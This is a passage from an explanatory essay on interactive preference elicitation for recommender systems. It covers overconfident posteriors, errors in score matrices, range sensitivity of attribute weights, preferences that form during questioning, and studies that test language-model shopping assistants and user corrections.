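Suppose two options are equally likely to be the best and one question separates them. The system assumes that answers are right 95% of the time, so after either answer it gives one option a probability of .95 and calculates a decision entropy of .286 bits. If the user is right only 70% of the time, the recommendation is wrong in 30% of interviews and the entropy should be .881 bits. Hellman and Raviv's upper bound on the probability of error, which is half the entropy, fails here because it assumes a correct posterior. It gives .143, less than half the true error rate of .30.

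Further answers make the system even more overconfident. If it asks the same question twice and gets matching answers, and the errors are independent, it calculates a 0.3% chance that the answer is wrong, when the true chance is 16%.

### Errors in the model

The score matrix is easy to get wrong, especially when a system such as Decisive extracts it from documents. Suppose a sale has ended and laptop A's price score should be 4 instead of 9. Laptop B is now the best choice under all four sets of weights. The system still uses the 9, so when the user says that price matters more than speed, it assigns a 96.4% probability to A being the best choice. More questions would only raise that probability, since the user's answers are correct and the mistake is in the matrix.

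The system can treat a doubtful score like an unknown weight and draw a value for it with every sample. With a 10% chance that the price score is really 4, the entropy after the answer "price" is .563 bits instead of .222. Looking up the current price would then gain .363 bits, while asking "Price or speed?" again would gain only .027. The system should check the price with the shop before it asks the user anything else.

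A missing dimension is harder to notice. Suppose the user dislikes laptop A's keyboard, but the table has no column for keyboards. When the system asks for a choice between A and B, the user picks B, which is also faster, and the system infers that speed matters to them. It may then recommend an even faster laptop with an even worse keyboard. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) explains that options differ in many ways at once, so a choice doesn't show which difference mattered. Its example is a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State, probably for its small classes and not because it comes first in the alphabet. People dismiss the alphabetical explanation without thinking about it, but a standard statistical model treats both as equally plausible.

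Questions that name two dimensions avoid this confusion, but they don't mention the keyboard either. The simplest remedy is to ask the user, at the start and again before the recommendation, whether anything else matters. Conflicting answers can also warn of a problem in a method like that of Escamocher and colleagues, which counts how many answers conflict with each set of weights. If users err 10% of the time, their true weights should conflict with about 3 answers out of 30. If even the best-fitting set conflicts with 9, either this user makes far more mistakes than expected or no set of weights describes their preferences.

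Some preferences have thresholds. A user who works on trains may find any laptop with a battery score below 5 useless, which rules out laptop B, however fast it is. A large enough weight on the battery would make laptop A win, but it would also favour battery life well beyond what the user needs. Other preferences interact, as when someone wants a hotel in a city but a campsite in the mountains.

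Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012), in *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation*, found signs of such interactions. They combined three locations, three types of accommodation and three types of trip into 27 holidays. Participants changed one property at a time to reach their favourite holiday, and then their least favourite. If preferences are additive, the best and worst holidays should differ on every property, but for 34% of the 32 participants, the two shared at least one. The true rate of interaction may be lower, because someone who doesn't care about accommodation has no reason to change it.

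The usual way to handle thresholds is to ask about firm limits before trade-offs. The system in *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* does this for homes, with limits such as the highest acceptable rent and the smallest acceptable floor area. But someone who names a rent limit of $1,000 might well pay $1,020 for a much better home, so it is safer to penalize options that violate a limit than to rule them out, unless the user confirms that the limit is absolute.

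An overconfident prior can keep the system from asking any questions. Suppose the system assigns a total probability of .001 to users who care more about speed. The decision entropy is then .011 bits, below any sensible threshold, so the system recommends A immediately. If it did ask, and assumed that answers were 90% accurate, a user who wants B would have to answer "speed" four times before B became the more likely choice.

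The housing study shows how much false confidence can reduce accuracy. A language model interviewed each simulated user about homes in Madrid. It then either set the feature weights itself or only ranked the features by importance, leaving the program to draw weights from a broad prior. After 25 comparisons, the system put 61.3% of pairs of homes in the right order with the broad prior, but only 48.8%, about the same as guessing, with the language model's weights. A fixed prior that the researchers wrote by hand reached 60.5%, so the broad prior's advantage came mostly from avoiding false confidence and hardly at all from the interview.

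*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) proposes a more selective remedy. The robot first learns from demonstrations, then chooses preference questions by information gain about the weights. Someone who shows it how to carry a cup of coffee may keep the cup away from the laptop but give little thought to how close the cup gets to people. The robot then starts with a misleading belief about that distance and has to use its first questions to correct it. The proposed method detects the neglected features and makes the prior flat for those alone, leaving the robot's other beliefs intact. In simulations, this improved the robot's behaviour by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with the standard method. If the detector wrongly flags a feature that the person demonstrated well, the robot discards good information.

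### When the list changes after the questions

Focusing on the decision makes some of these failures worse, because the system never asks about weights that seemed irrelevant. In the earlier example, the shop adds laptop C, which has an excellent screen. If C is added after the user has said "price", the decision entropy rises from .222 to 1.19 bits, with A and C equally likely. A system that targeted the weights would also have asked "Battery or screen?". If the user had answered "battery", its decision entropy after C was added would be only .67 bits, with a probability of .87 for A. The same problem can arise if the user remembers late in the interview that they need a certain battery life.

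Asking about fewer dimensions also makes the alarm for conflicting answers less useful, because the system collects fewer answers that could conflict. But when the problem is random mistakes, choosing questions to settle the decision is no worse than choosing them to learn the weights. It may even help, because the system will ask again about the trade-off that determines the choice.

A system can protect itself by asking a question or two about the most uncertain weights before it stops. It should also keep the user's answers, not just the posterior, so that it can start again from better assumptions. Similarly, when enough new homes come onto the market, the housing system can retrain its internal description of homes and then replay the user's earlier comparisons.

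### What "Which matters more?" means

Suppose a user's weight is .4 for battery and .2 for price. The system asks which matters more, and the user answers by comparing laptops A and B. Their battery scores differ by 2 points, which is worth 2 × .4 = .8, and their price scores differ by 6 points, worth 6 × .2 = 1.2. The user sensibly answers "price", and the system wrongly concludes that price has the larger weight. Repeating the question doesn't help, because the user will give the same answer again.

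A question about a dimension's importance is ambiguous unless it states the range of scores. Many systems rescale each dimension so that the worst option on the list gets 0 and the best gets 10. The weights should then depend on how much the options differ on each dimension, but people tend to say how important the dimension is in general.

Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives an example with three cars. The Accord costs $16,100, the Saturn $16,000 and the Cavalier $15,900. The buyer gives price a weight of .7 and fuel economy, performance and style .1 each. The Accord is best on everything but price, and the prices hardly differ. After rescaling, however, the $200 gap between the cheapest and most expensive cars counts as the full 10 points.

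The remedy in theory is to reduce the weight of any dimension on which the options are close together. A *range sensitivity index* measures how far people do this, from 0 for no adjustment to 1 for the full adjustment. The total scores of the three cars depend heavily on it:

| Adjustment of the weights | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (index 0) | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Partial (index .62) | 4.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
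| Full (index 1) | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Even with an index of .62, the buyer ends up with the Cavalier. Most people adjust less than that. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* tested two methods of finding weights and found that people adjusted too little with both. Monat puts the average index in those experiments at .34, and lists another study with the same average. In a third set of experiments, the range made no difference in five cases out of six. The exception used made-up scales that participants couldn't connect with anything they knew, so they had only the stated range to go by.

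The form of the question strongly affects the weights people give. According to Monat's summary of *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, the range sensitivity index was .12 when people rated importance directly, .62 with the swing method and .63 to .78 when they made explicit trade-offs. However, the trade-offs had their own bias, giving the most important dimension more weight than the other two methods did.

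A better question is therefore "Would you rather save $300 or have four more hours of battery life?" The user can answer it without working out what matters to them in general, and the system knows which amounts they compared. Asking them to choose between two complete laptops has the same advantages.

Monat would instead change the scale. The user names the best and worst values they can imagine, and the system scores every option between them. If a buyer considers $4,000 an excellent price for a television and $6,000 a terrible one, sets at $5,050 and $5,200 score 4.75 and 4.0. If those were the cheapest and most expensive sets on the list, rescaling to the list would give them 10 and 0. With Monat's scale, people can state importance in general terms, as they seem inclined to do anyway. The scale also stays the same when a new option arrives, whereas an unusually cheap television would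 change the price scores on a list-based scale. But the scores now depend on two imagined values, and a buyer who has just seen a $9,000 television may name different ones.

### Hard questions and tired users

As an interview goes on, the remaining options tend to be close in value, so the questions get harder just as the system is about to stop. For laptops A1 and A2, which differ by only .2 points, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the user will pick the better one just 55% of the time, so the answer provides only .007 bits of information. A system that assumes 90% accuracy for every question would count it as .531 bits. The mistake hardly matters to the user, who loses little with either laptop, but the system will report more certainty than the answers justify.

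Hard questions can also put people off. Pommeranz and colleagues cite an experiment by Aloysius and others in which users were less willing to accept a system that forced them to make explicit trade-offs. They felt that it took more effort, had more inner conflict, and thought the system was less accurate, though its advice was not necessarily worse.

In the holiday study, 32 participants, mostly students and researchers in information technology, expressed their preferences in eight ways and rated each method for effort and liking on seven-point scales. Sorting cards for all 27 holidays took the most effort, and people liked it least. Rating single features scored 1.9 for effort and 4.2 for liking, and rating complete holidays scored 2.8 and 3.9.

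For simple methods, participants generally preferred those that took less effort, with exceptions. They could also rate a holiday by adjusting a cartoon face until it showed how they felt. For complete holidays, this method scored 3.9 for effort, but its liking score of 4.2 was at least as high as the ordinary scale's. Pommeranz and colleagues suggest that people will accept more effort if they can express more, though the face may simply have been more fun. None of the eight methods was a plain choice between two options, so we can't infer from these figures how much effort a trade-off question takes.

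Their second study gives some evidence about fatigue. In about half an hour, 41 people rated 60 songs and pictures of celebrities. They had to give each item a thumbs up, thumbs down or neutral rating, and could add up to three further levels of detail. They gave an average of 1.9 levels in the first half and 1.8 in the second, so they tired only slightly. Familiarity made more difference, with 2.1 levels for familiar items and 1.7 for unfamiliar ones. But the study measured only how much people were willing to say, so it doesn't show whether they made more mistakes towards the end.

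### Preferences that form during the interview

The calculations so far assume that the user has fixed weights, which the questions gradually reveal. Many psychologists, however, believe that people partly construct their preferences when someone asks about them.

Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed *query theory* to explain why people demand more money for something they own than they would pay to buy it. According to the theory, people reach a judgment by asking themselves a series of questions. The early questions bring more reasons to mind than the later ones, partly because the first reasons make the others harder to recall. Owners think first of reasons to keep the thing, while buyers think first of reasons to do without it. When experimenters asked people to consider the reasons in the opposite order, the price gap shrank or disappeared.

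If the same is true of trade-off questions, a user who is asked about price first may come to see the whole choice as a matter of saving money. Bayes' rule can't represent this, because it gives the same posterior whatever the order of the answers. A shop could measure the effect by randomizing the question order across customers.

Answering one question may also change how a user answers later ones. Pommeranz and colleagues describe experiments by Simon and others in which people, while still deciding, came to value the qualities of the option they eventually chose more highly and those of the rejected option less. A user's answers may therefore become more consistent during an interview because the interview is shaping their preferences, and the system will treat that consistency as evidence that it has found preferences the user already had.

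In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that systems should help users construct preferences. Someone who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on a hiking boot, can't say how much of it they want. The paper divides features into three types for each user. The user can answer a plain question about a *search* feature, such as the price, but needs to see examples first for an *experience* feature and needs an explanation for a *credence* feature.

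One study asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. For each feature, participants could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once, and 44% asked for both examples and explanations. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. Most people could therefore state a preference once they had help, but the results don't show that they would state the same one a week later, or that they would have been less happy with a sweater chosen without the help.

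Saracay and colleagues then tested five language models, all older than the current best, as shopping assistants for simulated users of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received the user's full preferences at the start. When it had to talk to a user whose preferences were still forming, the user chose the right item only 27.6% of the time. The models asked questions and showed examples but typically explained nothing, and their item descriptions often left out features. When the researchers replaced one model's descriptions with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

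This is a serious objection to a system that only asks "Price or speed?", but a structured question can also help the user form a preference. "Would you rather have this cheap, slow laptop or that fast, expensive one?" gives the user two examples, and Saracay and colleagues say people need examples for experience features. The question may also draw attention to a dimension the user hadn't thought about. For technical features, the system can add a sentence of explanation. It can also offer "I don't know yet" as an answer. Without that option, a user who has no preference will have to guess, and the system will treat the guess as 90% reliable.

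Merker and colleagues tested whether an explanation improves people's answers. Twelve people compared pairs of robot movements, and in half of the conditions the robot first told them which feature it was unsure about. The explanations significantly improved learning, made the questions easier and reduced the workload. But one participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and the simulations suggest that this is a problem. With the standard prior, answers that considered only the named feature eventually led to worse results than ordinary answers, because they gave no information about how to balance it against the rest. An explanation in a trade-off question should therefore cover both sides.

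Saracay and colleagues' model assumes that users never forget or revise a preference. With real users, a system may do better to give older answers less weight, or to ask whether they still hold.

### Checking the answers

A system can estimate how reliable its users are by repeating some questions, instead of assuming a value. If answers are right with probability r and errors are independent, two answers to the same question agree with probability r² + (1 − r)². This is .905 for users who are right 95% of the time and .58 for those who are right 70% of the time. One interview contains too few repeated questions for a good estimate, but a shop can combine interviews from many customers.

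Within an interview, the system can treat the user's reliability as another unknown. If it considers 95% and 70% equally likely in the example at the start of this section, it reports .669 bits of entropy after one answer instead of .286. If the user contradicts themselves when asked the same question again, the probability that their reliability is 70% rises from .50 to .82.

People tend to repeat their earlier answers, so a better check is to ask about the deciding trade-off again later in different words. After "Price or speed?", for example, the system can ask the user to choose between two laptops that differ mainly in price and speed. If the answers conflict, the user may have made a random mistake or misunderstood the range of scores, and the system can ask which answer to keep. Rewording won't remove every systematic error. The people in Sun and colleagues' study, for example, stopped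 adjusting too soon in the same direction each time.

In a *sensitivity check*, the system changes an assumption and sees whether its recommendation changes too, which requires no input from the user. With the original laptops and prior, the answer "price" leads to laptop A whatever the reliability. The answer "speed" leads to laptop B only if answers are right more than 75% of the time, because the prior odds on A are three to one. Recommending B after one answer therefore depends on an untested assumption about the user, so the system should ask again first.

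Escamocher and colleagues' method counts conflicts and doesn't require an assumed error rate. It stops only when every set of weights within two conflicts of the lowest count has the same best option. With 1,000 options and four dimensions, it found the right option in all 100 simulated interviews at each error rate up to 15%. The success rate fell to 94% when users made mistakes 20% of the time and to 88% at 25%. Escamocher and colleagues recommend a margin wider than two conflicts for higher error rates, so the designer still needs some idea of how reliable users are.

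In simulated interviews with a 10% error rate, a minimax-regret method, which treats every answer as certain, found the right option 60% of the time with three dimensions and only 28% with six. A Bayesian method that allowed for mistakes was right at least 97% of the time. Tolerating mistakes therefore matters far more than whether the method is Bayesian. But all the simulated mistakes were random. If a user consistently misunderstands the range of prices, their answers may fit the wrong weights perfectly and never conflict with each other.

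### Letting users correct the system

Users can catch some errors if they can see what the system has inferred about them. Wojtowicz and colleagues built a system that describes its conclusions in words. A language model lists reasons for choosing one option or another and condenses them into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth for films. After each choice, the system shows three possible conclusions, for example that the user loves highly emotional films. In one version the user can accept or remove each conclusion, and in another they can move it along a scale from "prefer to skip" to "love".

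They tested this on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Each person made 20 choices, and the researchers measured how well the system predicted choices it had not used for learning. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with using the same ten dimensions without corrections:

| Type of correction | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
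| Move along a scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

All the changes except the small decline were statistically significant. These figures use settings that the researchers chose by cross-validation after the experiment. The settings used during the experiment had given the corrections too much influence. Corrections helped most when the system had seen only a few choices, which is the usual situation in a short interview.

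Despite the decline for films, participants clearly preferred the summaries that included their corrections and rated the predictions as more accurate, even though accept-or-remove corrections hadn't improved accuracy at all. A user's approval of a description of their preferences therefore doesn't show that it predicts what they will choose.

The pairs of options in this experiment did not depend on earlier answers, and Wojtowicz and colleagues leave the choice of informative questions to future work. It would make sense for a laptop recommender to show the two or three beliefs its recommendation depends on. Few users will check ten weights, but most can respond to "We chose A because you would rather save money than have a faster laptop."

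### What simulated users cannot show

The housing study used simulated users. In half of the runs, a language model played one of four characters, such as a student on a tight budget. In the other half, a formula with hidden weights picked a home according to the Bradley-Terry model. The researchers acknowledge that their characters are stereotypes and may not decide as people do, and they leave tests with real users to future work.

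Simulations are good for measuring computing time and testing how a method copes with a particular kind of mistake, and they provide a right answer for comparison, which real users don't. But a simulated user has only the weaknesses programmed into it. If it answers according to the model the system assumes, the system's confidence will look justified, as ALEC's mostly did when its assumptions about errors were realistic. Real customers also get bored, misread price ranges and discover halfway through that they care about the keyboard, none of which happens when a formula generates the answers. A language model may imitate some of this behavior, but the simulation alone can't show whether it does so as often as real customers.

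Tests with people need another source of right answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues used the participants' later choices, which contain mistakes too. Merker and colleagues told participants what the robot should do, including keeping the cup upright and away from the laptop, and then measured how well it learned those goals. Huber and colleagues did much the same with students choosing ski trips for a company. Assigned goals make errors easy to measure, but participants who are given them don't have to work out what they want.
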